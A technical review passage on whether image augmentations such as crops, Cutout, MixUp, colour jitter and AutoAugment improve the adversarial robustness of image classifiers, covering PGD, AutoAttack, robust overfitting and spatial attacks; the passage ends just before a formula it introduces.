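# Which image augmentations improve adversarial robustness, and why

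## Adversarial training, image augmentation and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a classifier mislabels it. The change is usually too faint for a person to notice. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to label such images correctly. Image augmentation means training a classifier on cropped, mirrored, recoloured or partly covered copies of the training images, so that training covers more variety than the dataset contains. Augmentation reliably helps ordinary image classifiers, but researchers have disputed since 2020 whether it helps robust ones. Their experiments draw on the same few attacks, training methods and measurements.

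### The attacker's budget

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks, with 10,000 of them set aside for testing. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, which makes 3,072 numbers per image.

The threat model specifies what an attacker may do. The usual one for CIFAR-10 lets the attacker change each of an image's 3,072 pixel values, which range from 0 to 255, by at most 8. On a scale from 0 to 1, this perturbation budget is ε = 8/255, or about 3%. The limit is in the l-infinity norm, which measures a change by its largest single component.

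For a dull orange pixel with the values (200, 120, 46), the attacker may set red anywhere from 192 to 208, green from 112 to 128 and blue from 38 to 54. Hardly anyone would notice the difference. The changes do damage because the attacker picks a direction for each of the image's 3,072 values so that thousands of small changes add up inside the network. Most tests assume a white-box setting, where the attacker has the network's weights and can compute the gradient of the loss (the network's error score) with respect to every pixel value. The sign of the gradient gives the direction that increases the error.

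The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one full-size step in that direction. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used it to attack an ordinary network for handwritten digits. Accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4%, though the budget was far larger, at 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale.

Two numbers therefore describe any classifier in this field. Clean accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack.

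### Training against the attack

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of robust training as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the attacker's change to the image and L for the loss. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the change within the budget that increases the loss most. In the outer minimization, the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that change. Adversarial training alternates between the two, generating new adversarial examples against the current network at each step and then updating the weights on them.

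Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point inside the budget and repeats a small step:

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\left(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x} L(\theta,\, x+\delta^{(k)},\, y)\right)$$

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size α = 2. Suppose the random nudge moves the red value from 200 to 203. Two upward steps bring it to 205 and then 207. A third would bring it to 209, which is outside the budget, so clipping reduces it to 208. If the gradient at this pixel changes sign on a later step because other pixels have changed, the value drops to 206 and may rise again.

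Their network reached 87.3% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against the seven-step PGD used in training and 45.8% against 20-step PGD. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points.

TRADES, a variant of adversarial training from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, lets researchers adjust how much clean accuracy they give up for robustness. Where Mądry's objective compares only the prediction on the attacked image with the correct label, TRADES compares the prediction on the clean image with the label and adds a weighted penalty for any gap between the network's predictions on the clean and attacked images. Its attack searches for the change to the image that widens this gap. When Zhang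 and colleagues raised the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. Some augmentation experiments use TRADES and others use Mądry's objective, which is one reason to compare an augmentation with the baseline in its own paper before comparing it with results from other papers.

### Why AutoAttack replaced PGD as the test

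Robust accuracy is measured against a particular attack, so if that attack fails for a technical reason, the network looks more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two such failures of PGD.

One problem is PGD's fixed step size, with which progress stalls after a few iterations and more iterations help little. The other is the usual loss, cross-entropy. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss shrinks towards zero, and computer arithmetic rounds it to exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. A network can reach this state without being more robust, because multiplying all its output scores by a large constant flattens the gradient without changing any decision. Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10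 model, against which PGD was nearly useless until they divided the scores by a constant.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks with nothing to tune:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It begins with large steps and halves them when progress slows, restarting from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD on a second loss, which divides the gap between the correct class's score and a rival's by another difference of scores. Rescaling the outputs cancels out.
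- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces an error.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradient at all, only random search over the network's outputs.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran all four on 49 published models whose outputs involve no randomness. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one model, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13. The ranking also changed, as one defence fell from a reported 68.7% to 36.5%. That put it below Mądry's model from years earlier, which fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%.

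Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. Any attack gives only an upper bound on a model's true robustness, because a better attack may find errors that the first one missed. The public leaderboard RobustBench therefore lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known estimate from any attack. It held more than 120 models by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

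Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, found that one augmentation recipe's large robustness gain under PGD almost vanished under AutoAttack. PGD is still used to track a network's robustness during training, when running AutoAttack's full set of attacks would take too much compute.

### Robust overfitting and two remedies

Adversarially trained networks get worse if they are trained for too long, which seldom happens with ordinary deep networks. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this effect robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. Late in training, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images. The fall begins soon after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates).

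In their CIFAR-10 run, robust accuracy under PGD peaked at 56.8% and ended at 48.6%. It also fell on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, from a peak of 28.1% to 21.4%, and on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, from 37.3% to 14.5% with a budget of 4/255.

Clean accuracy can rise while robust accuracy falls, so it can't be used to detect the drop. Li and Spratling trained a small network, PreAct ResNet-18, with standard crops and flips. Between its most robust epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and its last, clean accuracy rose from 82.5% to 84.0%, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.2% to 42.5%.

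Papers therefore report results for two saved copies of each network. The best checkpoint comes from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy, and the end checkpoint comes from the last epoch. The gap between their robust accuracies measures the overfitting. A smaller gap is useful only if the augmentation raises the end checkpoint's accuracy, since lowering the best checkpoint's accuracy also closes the gap.

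Early stopping means using the best checkpoint from training. Choosing it by its score on the test images is a mild form of cheating, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and used those to choose. The resulting robust error was 46.9%, against 46.7% when they chose on the test set. With early stopping, plain PGD training reached 42.3% robust error, slightly better than the 43.4% of the best published TRADES result on the same architecture. The final checkpoint of ordinary adversarial training is therefore a weak baseline for judging an augmentation.

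Weight averaging is the other remedy. During training, the trainer maintains a second set of weights, θ′, as a running average of the first:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

The trainer repeats this after every update and evaluates the network with θ′ in place of θ. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) set τ to 0.999, so each new set of weights initially makes up one thousandth of θ′, and its share halves about every 700 updates. At their batch size, 700 updates take roughly seven of the 400 training epochs.

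Because the average mostly reflects recent weights, it cannot prevent a long decline in robustness. In Li and Spratling's baseline, averaging raised the best checkpoint's accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.2% to 49.2%, but the end checkpoint's only from 42.5% to 42.9%. Averaging works better when something else, such as augmentation, has already stopped the decline.

### The augmentation operations

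The training code picks random settings for each augmentation every time it loads an image, so 200 epochs of training can use 200 versions of the same photograph. The operations fall into four groups.

Geometric operations move the contents of an image. Pad-and-crop adds a border, usually 4 pixels wide, and cuts a 32 × 32 window from the enlarged image at random, which shifts the picture by up to 4 pixels each way. A horizontal flip mirrors the image. These two are the usual baseline, and results labelled "no augmentation" in a table often still include them. Translation shifts the image along one axis and leaves an empty strip behind, while rotation turns the image. Shear slides each row sideways (or each column up or down) in proportion to its position, so a rectangle becomes a parallelogram. Li and Spratling tested rotations from 3 to 31 degrees and shifts from 1 pixel to 11 pixels, which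 is about a third of the image's width.

Colour and tone operations leave everything in place and change the values. The table applies them to the orange pixel from the attack example.

| Operation | What it does | (200, 120, 46) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, factor 0 | Moves each pixel towards a grey of the same lightness; factor 0 goes all the way | (135, 135, 135) |
| Brightness, factor 0.5 | Multiplies every value by the factor | (100, 60, 23) |
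| Contrast, factor 0.5 | Pulls values towards the image's average grey, here 128 | (164, 124, 87) |
| Sharpness | Blends the image with a blurred copy, or exaggerates its difference from one | Depends on neighbouring pixels |
| Equalise | Respaces the values in each channel so that they fill the range about evenly | Depends on the whole image |
| Posterise, 4 bits | Stores each value with fewer bits, so smooth gradations turn into flat steps | (192, 112, 32) |
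| Solarise, threshold 128 | Inverts only the values at or above the threshold | (55, 120, 46) |
| Invert | Replaces each value v by 255 − v, as in a photographic negative | (55, 135, 209) |

Occluding and patching operations cover part of the image. Cutout places a blank square at a random position. Rebuffi and colleagues used squares 16 pixels wide, filled them with the dataset's average colour and let them extend past the image's edge. Random erasing is similar but uses rectangles of varying size and proportions. CutMix fills the covered area with the matching part of a different training image and mixes the two images' labels in proportion to their areas. If part of a truck picture covers a quarter of a cat picture, the label becomes 75% cat and 25% truck.

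Blending has one main representative, MixUp. It lays two whole images over each other like a double exposure and mixes their labels in the same ratio:

$$x' = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)x_2, \qquad y' = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda)y_2$$

The mixing weight λ is drawn from a beta distribution with parameter α. A small α, such as the 0.2 that Rebuffi and colleagues used by default, mostly gives weights near 0 or 1, so one image dominates and the other is barely visible. A large α gives more even blends.

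AutoAugment and RandAugment combine such operations, mainly geometric and tonal ones. AutoAugment uses reinforcement learning to search for which operations to apply, how often and how strongly. The search takes a lot of compute, so most people reuse the published policies, which its developers tuned for clean accuracy. The original AutoAugment recipe included flips, pad-and-crop and a 16-pixel Cutout, but Li and Spratling suspect that some later papers used the name for the colour-and-shape part alone.

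RandAugment picks N operations at random from a fixed pool, rather than using a learned policy, and applies them in sequence at one shared strength M, so only N and M need tuning. Rebuffi and colleagues used a pool of 15 operations. Besides operations from the first two families, it contained AutoContrast, which stretches an image's pixel values to fill the full range, and SolarizeAdd, which adds a constant to the darker pixel values.

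### Which operations change low-level features

Low-level features are properties that can be detected in a small patch of an image, such as edges, texture, colour and small differences between neighbouring pixels. High-level features, such as a wing or a wheel, require a larger part of the image to recognise.

Flips and whole-pixel shifts preserve nearly all local detail, although a shift loses whatever moves out of the frame and a flip mirrors the direction of slanted edges. Rotation and shear disturb fine texture a little, because the moved pixels no longer line up with the grid. Cutout and CutMix destroy what lies under the patch and add an artificial edge around it, but leave every other pixel unchanged. MixUp changes every pixel by blending in a second image, whose edges and textures show through everywhere.

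The tonal operations have quite different effects. Moderate changes of brightness or contrast stretch or compress the gradations but preserve their order, except where values hit the limits of the range. The colour operation can remove hue without changing the light and dark pattern. Posterising to 4 bits leaves 16 possible levels per channel, spaced 16 apart, and erases any finer gradation. The attacker's budget of 8 in either direction is about as wide as one of these steps. Solarising breaks a smooth highlight at the threshold, where values jump from bright to dark.

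Rebuffi and colleagues proposed that augmentations for robustness need to preserve low-level features, but that term is loose. Invert, for example, leaves every edge in place and at full strength, but swaps each edge's light and dark sides and replaces each colour with its complement. Whether it preserves low-level features depends on which features matter to the network.

### Augmentation comes before the attack

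A training pipeline could augment the image and then attack the result, or attack first and augment afterwards. Rebuffi and colleagues tried both and found the first order significantly better. With T for a randomly drawn augmentation and y′ for the label after any mixing, the objective becomes:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,T}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, T(x)+\delta,\, y')\right]$$

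The reverse order would train on T(x + δ), so the augmentation would distort the perturbation. A CutMix patch covering a quarter of the image removes a quarter of the perturbation, and halving the brightness reduces a change of 8 to 4. Posterising to 4 bits does more damage. It turns every red value from 192 to 207 into 192, so a change to the orange pixel's red value survives only if it reaches 208, the top of the budget. Some operations enlarge the perturbation instead. Doubling the contrast, for example, would turn a change of 8 into 16, twice what the threat model allows.

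Either way, the network would train against a different attack from the one it will face. Test images normally aren't augmented, and the attacker can use the full budget and choose every pixel change for the exact image the network receives. Augmenting first keeps these conditions during training, because PGD works directly on the cropped, recoloured or patched image.

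## Augmentation without adversarial training

Ordinary training on augmented images is faster than adversarial training, which has to run a multi-step attack before each weight update, but it gives almost no robustness against the usual attacks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with augmentation but without adversarial training. Its robust accuracy was 0.00% under AutoAttack at 4/255, half the usual perturbation limit.

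Augmentation does change how such networks behave under much weaker attacks, and under attacks that move or recolour the whole image.

### Attacks with very small budgets

Researchers usually test a new augmentation on top of crops and flips, and apply it to a fixed share of the training images. Any gain in robustness might then come from the crops and flips. *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness* (Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues, 2024) separated the effect of the new augmentation from that of crops and flips. Its baseline was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 with no augmentation.

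They compared MixUp, CutMix, Cutout, images from a diffusion model (on CIFAR-10 only) and Manifold MixUp, which blends the network's internal representations of two images. Their "classical" augmentation was a random mix of crops, flips, rotations and changes of up to 25% in brightness, contrast and saturation. They tested each method alone and with the classical mix, applied it to 10% to 100% of the training images at ten different rates, and averaged the results of three runs.

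The attack was PGD with 100 steps, and the main measure was the share of attacked images that the network misclassified. The main comparisons used tiny budgets of 1/255 in the l-infinity norm or 0.1 in the l2 norm. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an l2 budget limits the total change to the image. An l2 budget of 0.1 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by less than half a level on the 0-to-255 scale.

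The table gives the direction of each effect compared with no augmentation.

| Augmentation | Clean accuracy, used alone | Robustness, used alone | Robustness, with the classical mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical mix | Much higher | Much higher | – |
| Cutout | Slightly higher | Slightly lower | Much higher |
| CutMix | Much higher | Much lower | Slightly higher |
| Manifold MixUp | Much higher | Much lower | Slightly higher |
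| MixUp | Slightly lower | Much lower | Slightly higher |
| Diffusion images | Much lower | About the same | Slightly higher |

Better clean accuracy therefore did not reliably come with lower adversarial risk. CutMix and Manifold MixUp removed many clean errors and still made the network easier to attack, and the harm grew with the share of images they altered. (The result for diffusion images is less certain, since the paper reports a strong fall in clean accuracy in one passage and an improvement in another.)

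Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues concluded that the newer methods improve robustness only in combination with the classical mix. This overstates the benefit of most of them. The classical mix improved robustness more by itself than with MixUp, CutMix or Manifold MixUp added, so these three seem to have reduced its benefit. Adding Cutout left the benefit roughly intact.

All of these differences disappear at realistic perturbation budgets. At 1/255, the CIFAR-10 networks misclassified roughly 60% to 95% of attacked images, depending on the augmentation. Every network misclassified about 88% or more at 2/255 and over 99.7% at 8/255.

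An earlier study from the same group in Linz, *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020), gives a reason to doubt even the benefit of the classical mix. It used a ResNet-50 and l2 budgets of 0.25 and 0.5. MixUp again increased the risk under attack, but this time it lowered the clean error. The classical mix gave the lowest clean error, but applying it to a larger share of the images raised the risk under a 100-step attack, though not under a 10-step attack.

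Both studies also relied on PGD, which can overestimate the robustness of very confident networks because their gradients vanish. MixUp's blended labels discourage extreme confidence, so PGD may have been more effective against the MixUp networks than against the others, exaggerating the gap between them. AutoAttack's second loss would have helped to test this.

Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues looked for the cause of the vulnerability with two further measures. The first, which they called decision-function roughness, is how often the predicted class changes at random points a fixed small distance from each image. Networks with rougher decision functions were also easier to attack. But in the main comparison on CIFAR-10, the class changed at no more than about 1% of the random points, while the l2 attack fooled the networks on roughly half of the test images or more. Random noise almost never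 points in the directions that an attacker finds with gradients, which is also why adding random variety to the training images does so little against pixel attacks.

The second measure distinguishes robust features from non-robust ones. Both predict the label, but a small, deliberate change to the image can make a non-robust feature predict the wrong class. For each augmented image, the researchers checked whether its nearest neighbour was another image augmented in the same way, an image built from robust features or an image built from non-robust ones. The nearest neighbour was built from non-robust features for 54% of CutMix images and 53% of MixUp images, compared with 28% for Cutout and 13% for the classical mix.

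That ordering matches the order of vulnerability, but it may partly reflect how scattered the images are. CutMix images were also the most likely to have a robust nearest neighbour (30%, against 9% for the classical mix), because so few of them resembled one another. The ratio of non-robust to robust neighbours was 1.8 for CutMix and 2.8 for Cutout, although CutMix reduced robustness far more.

### Ordinary training on filtered images

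In one experiment, crops and flips more than doubled the robust accuracy of an ordinarily trained network, even under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues made the unusual training images with a method from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), who had argued that networks are vulnerable because they learn the non-robust features in the data during ordinary training.

The recipe begins with an adversarially trained network. For each training photograph x, it records g(x), the network's internal representation just before the output layer. It then takes an unrelated image from the dataset and adjusts its pixels, over 1,000 steps, to solve

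$$\min_{x_r}\; \lVert g(x) - g(x_r) \rVert_2$$

The finished image x_r gets the label of the original photograph. It matches that photograph in the features the robust network uses. Its other features are left over from the unrelated image and have no systematic connection with the label. A dataset of such images should contain only robust features.

Li and colleagues trained networks without adversarial examples and varied only the augmentation. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, allowing perturbations of up to 0.5 in the l2 norm and 4/255 in the l-infinity norm.

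| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, l2 | Robust accuracy, l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.82% | 8.24% | 4.27% |
| Flip | 79.77% | 14.23% | 8.45% |
| Crop | 80.27% | 18.83% | 12.47% |
| Flip and crop | 81.79% | 19.49% | 12.37% |
| Flip, crop and colour jitter | 82.51% | 20.76% | 12.76% |

Cropping accounts for most of the gain. Colour jitter added 1.3 points under the l2 attack. This small gain may be real, since results in a similar experiment varied by about half a point between runs. The ablation matters for judging earlier work because other researchers had called such datasets non-robust after training on them without augmentation.

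The result does not carry over to ordinary photographs, because the robustness came indirectly from adversarial training. The adversarially trained source network had already learned which features to rely on, and the recipe removed the other features from the images. Augmentation then helped a new network learn the remaining features, probably by making individual training images harder to memorise.

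Ordinary photographs still contain their non-robust features. When a training program mirrors a photograph of a cat or shifts it by three pixels, they mostly survive and the label is still "cat", so the network still benefits from using them. This is consistent with the 0.00% that Li and colleagues measured on ordinary data.

Combining filtering with augmentation did not always produce robustness either. Li and colleagues also tried contrastive learning, in which a network learns without labels by matching heavily augmented copies of the same image. A network trained this way on a similar filtered dataset had a robust accuracy of only 0.23% at a perturbation size of 4/255.

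### Attacks that rotate, shift or recolour the image

An attacker may also alter the whole image, for example by tilting it or making it darker. Such changes can far exceed any small pixel budget and still leave the picture easy for a person to recognise. Ordinary training with augmentation can work very well against them, although two studies seem to disagree about this.

In *Beyond Lp Norms*, Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang tested 24 transformations on ImageNet photographs, covering geometry, noise, blur, brightness and contrast, and simulated weather. For each image, the attacker tried 50 random settings of a transformation and kept the most damaging one. The defence was ordinary training with one new random transformation applied to each image at every step.

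Training with all 24 transformations raised average accuracy under these attacks from 21.4% to 50.0%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 68.4% to 71.8%, though the baseline used no augmentation. Defences against a single transformation did even better on a 10-class subset of ImageNet. Training with random rotations raised accuracy under the rotation attack from 50% to 82.7%. Training on the matching transformation raised accuracy under brightness and contrast attacks by an average of 61 points.

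In *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, Barbany Mayor (2020) found the opposite on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The attacker could rotate a digit by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels, and kept whichever of 10 random tries was worst for the network. Under this attack, a network with standard training scored 27.19% and one trained with augmentation scored 14.18%.

That experiment augmented the training images with horizontal flips. The attacker didn't use flips, and the network never saw a rotated or shifted digit in training. The program also drew the flips once, before training began, so they were the same in every epoch. Flipping is a poor choice for digits because mirrored 2s and 7s don't appear in the test set. Barbany Mayor blamed the mismatch between the augmentation and the attack, and expected training on the attack's transformations to help.

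An earlier experiment supports that explanation. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed the same rotations and shifts on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with proportionally larger shifts on ImageNet. They trained with a new random rotation and shift at every step, then tested with a stronger attack, a grid search over 775 combinations of angle and shift.

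| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 95.8% | 58.9% | 32.9% |
| Worst of 10 random rotations and shifts | 97.3% | 69.2% | 52.8% |
| Adversarial training in the l-infinity norm | 1.2% | 6.0% | – |

On MNIST, then, matching augmentation almost solved the problem that flips had made worse.

The ImageNet column is harder to reconcile with Sehwag and colleagues' finding that one random transformation per step worked about as well as picking the worst of 10, with a sixth of the computation. They used the 10-class subset and tested robustness with 50 random tries. On the full 1,000 classes and under the grid search, Engstrom and colleagues gained only 1.5 points from random transformations and 21 from the worst of 10. Random augmentation seems to be enough when there are few classes and the attacker's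 search is limited. Harder tasks require searching for the worst transformation during training, which is already a simple form of adversarial training.

Random augmentation can defend against rotations and shifts because the attacker controls only three numbers, an angle and two offsets. Over many epochs, random draws come close to most combinations an attacker could choose. But an attacker who alters the pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image controls 3,072 numbers. Even if each value could only go up or down by the full budget, there would be 2³⁰⁷² patterns, and random sampling would almost never hit a damaging one.

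Gradients help little in attacks that rotate and shift an image, although they make pixel attacks very effective. The loss has many small peaks as the angle and position change, and gradient steps get stuck on them. Engstrom and colleagues reduced the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 20.1% with just 10 random tries, whereas a 200-step gradient attack left it at 62.7%.

Robustness to one kind of attack barely extends to another. On ImageNet, the networks that Sehwag and colleagues trained on single transformations gained 8 to 20 points on average against related transformations, except for noise, where the gain was 6. Against unrelated transformations, they did slightly worse on average. Their network for the 10-class subset, trained on all the transformations, had 0% robust accuracy against pixel changes of 2/255. Conversely, adversarial training on pixel changes left the MNIST network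 in the last row of the table far more vulnerable to rotations and shifts than standard training did.

The two kinds of defence can be combined. When Sehwag and colleagues added l-infinity adversarial examples to the training data, the network reached 64% against that attack and lost only 1% to 5% of its robustness to the transformations.

### Reducing bit depth at test time

Posterising can also serve as a preprocessing defence. The deployed system rounds every incoming image to fewer colour levels before classifying it, in the hope of erasing the attacker's changes. Posterising the training images, by contrast, changes what the network learns but leaves the test images at full precision.

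Rounding to 4 bits erases many small changes but enlarges those that reach the next step. If an attacker raises the orange pixel's red value from 200 to 208, the rounded value moves from 192 to 208, so a change of 8 becomes 16. A blue value of 46 rounds down to 32, but raising it by only 2 moves the rounded value to 48.

Suppose an attacker raises many values by 8, and the values are spread evenly over the 16 positions within a step. After rounding, half of the values stay the same and the other half rise by 16. The average change is still 8, so rounding makes the attack uneven but doesn't weaken it on average.

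Bit-depth reduction can nevertheless make a network look robust. A rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient through it is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, gets around this easily. The attacker can apply the rounding when computing the network's output but ignore it when computing the gradient, or can use random search, as AutoAttack's Square Attack does. Such attacks removed most or all of the apparent robustness of bit-depth reduction and similar defences when the network had only ordinary training.

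A network trained on posterised images has no rounding step at test time, so an attacker can compute its gradients in the usual way. If posterising helps during adversarial training, the benefit must therefore come from the weights the network learns.

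## Early tests in adversarial training: Cutout, MixUp, colour jitter and AutoAugment

In adversarial training, the network becomes robust by training on attacked images, and augmentation is added only to prevent robust overfitting, the loss of robust accuracy late in training. Early stopping already recovers most of that loss with almost no extra compute, so an augmentation is worth adding only if it does better. In the first large tests, in 2020, hardly any did. AutoAugment appeared to beat early stopping in 2021, but most of its lead disappeared when it was re-tested under a stronger attack.

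### Cutout and MixUp against early stopping

Rice and colleagues tested Cutout and MixUp in the paper that named robust overfitting. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs against ten-step PGD and tested it with the same attack. They tried Cutout squares from 2 to 20 pixels wide and MixUp parameters α from 0.2 to 2.0. For Cutout, robustness at the end of training was highest with 14-pixel squares, which cover about a fifth of the image. For MixUp, it was highest with α = 1.4, which gives fairly even blends of two images.

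| Method | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, final | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Clean accuracy, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on validation images | 53.3% | 53.1% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% | 83.6% | 83.2% |
| MixUp | 53.7% | 50.9% | 81.0% | 76.7% |

In the first row, "final" means the checkpoint chosen using the validation images. In the other rows, it means an average over the last five epochs.

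Without early stopping, Cutout and MixUp both ended about two points below early stopping alone. When combined with early stopping, Cutout matched it and MixUp beat it by 0.4 points. That lead is weak evidence that MixUp helps, because the best checkpoint was the one with the highest robust accuracy on the test images. MixUp's robust accuracy fluctuated a lot from epoch to epoch, which made a high score by chance more likely.

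Changing the augmentation strength didn't help. Weak settings failed to prevent the overfitting, and strong ones made the network learn less from the training images. With Cutout, robust accuracy declined late in training at every patch size, though less with larger patches. MixUp partly prevented the decline, but its final robust accuracy was no better than with early stopping, and it lost several points of clean accuracy.

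Rice and colleagues concluded that no single remedy improved significantly on early stopping except adding 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier, which raised the best checkpoint's robust accuracy to 59.8%.

Cutout and MixUp both reduced overfitting in this work, but not by enough to make early stopping unnecessary. Cutout's best checkpoint also had 1.8 points more clean accuracy than the early-stopped baseline at the same robustness. Later papers often cite these results as evidence that augmentation fails in adversarial training, which is a little too strong.

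### Colour jitter and greyscale under a stronger attack

Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained more than 150 robust networks at DeepMind for *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) to find out which parts of the training procedure matter. They tested augmentations on a Wide ResNet-28-10, which has 28 layers and ten times the usual width.

Their protocol was stricter than Rice and colleagues'. They trained two networks for each setting, stopped both early and kept the one with the higher robust accuracy on validation images. They then attacked it on the full test set with AutoAttack's two versions of Auto-PGD and with MultiTargeted, another gradient attack. On two published networks, this combination gave robust accuracies within a tenth of a point of those from the full AutoAttack.

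Colour jitter randomly changes an image's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Gowal and colleagues' version also converted 20% of the images to greyscale at every jitter strength, so the run at strength 0 tested greyscale conversion alone. They also included AugMix, which blends several differently altered copies of the same image. In a second series of runs, half of each training batch came from a set of 500,000 extra images.

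| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips (baseline) | 84.85% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| Baseline with greyscale | 84.29% | 51.49% | 58.70% |
| With greyscale and jitter 0.1 | 84.19% | 50.87% | 58.27% |
| With greyscale and jitter 0.2 | 83.80% | 51.10% | 58.43% |
| With greyscale and jitter 0.3 | 82.87% | 50.89% | 57.98% |
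| With greyscale and jitter 0.4 | 83.42% | 50.01% | 57.04% |
| With greyscale and jitter 0.5 | 83.43% | 49.51% | 57.20% |
| AutoAugment | 86.24% | 50.37% | 56.57% |
| AugMix | 82.05% | 50.12% | 56.62% |
| RandAugment | 85.01% | 47.37% | 52.48% |

Greyscale alone raised robust accuracy by 0.69 points, or by 0.29 with the extra images. The strongest jitter lowered robust accuracy by 1.29 points compared with plain crops and flips, and by 1.98 points compared with the greyscale run. Jitter up to a strength of 0.3 made little difference to robust accuracy in either series.

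Many of these differences are close to the variation between runs. Ten runs of the baseline gave 50.80% with a spread of ±0.23 points, while every other row reports the better of two runs, which slightly inflates its result. AutoAugment's deficit of 0.43 points is therefore hard to tell from zero. The gain from greyscale looks more reliable without the extra images than with them, where the spread was ±0.25. RandAugment's loss of 3.43 points is far too large to be noise, but Gowal and colleagues used its default settings and thought it would need tuning to be competitive.

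The ready-made recipes fell further behind when the extra images were added. AutoAugment's deficit grew from 0.43 to 1.84 points, and RandAugment's from 3.43 to 5.93. One plausible reason is that a network trained on ten times as many photographs overfits less, so the distorted images do their usual harm but have less overfitting to reduce.

None of these runs used weight averaging, which Gowal and colleagues studied separately in the same paper. The following year, Rebuffi and colleagues combined weight averaging with CutMix and reached 60.07%.

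### AutoAugment and the consistency loss

Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion about AutoAugment in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*. They used the same small network as Rice and colleagues and followed their training details. When they first trained without the usual crops and flips, robust accuracy under ten-step PGD rose only during the first 5% of training and then fell. Since crops and flips were already suppressing some of the overfitting, they reasoned that a more varied set of augmentations might suppress the rest.

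Tack and colleagues then added augmentations one at a time and measured the fully trained networks' accuracy under 100-step PGD. Crops and flips gave 44.86%, adding Cutout raised this to 49.95%, and the complete AutoAugment recipe reached 55.18%. The baseline's best checkpoint had reached 52.67%, so AutoAugment without early stopping appeared to beat the baseline with it. From these results, they claimed that diverse augmentation prevents robust overfitting.

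Their own method adds a consistency loss to AutoAugment. For each training image x, the program draws two random augmentations, T₁ and T₂, and attacks each augmented copy separately, which gives two perturbations, δ₁ and δ₂. The consistency loss then penalises any difference between the network's predictions on the two attacked copies:

$$L_{\mathrm{con}} = \mathrm{JS}\left(\hat f(T_1(x)+\delta_1;\tau)\,\big\|\,\hat f(T_2(x)+\delta_2;\tau)\right)$$

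JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and equals zero when they match. Adversarially trained networks tend to be unconfident, so the temperature τ sharpens their predictions before the comparison. Tack and colleagues set τ to 0.5, which means squaring each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Predictions of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 78%, 20% and 2%.

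The full objective averages the ordinary adversarial loss over the two copies and adds the consistency term with a weight λ, usually 1:

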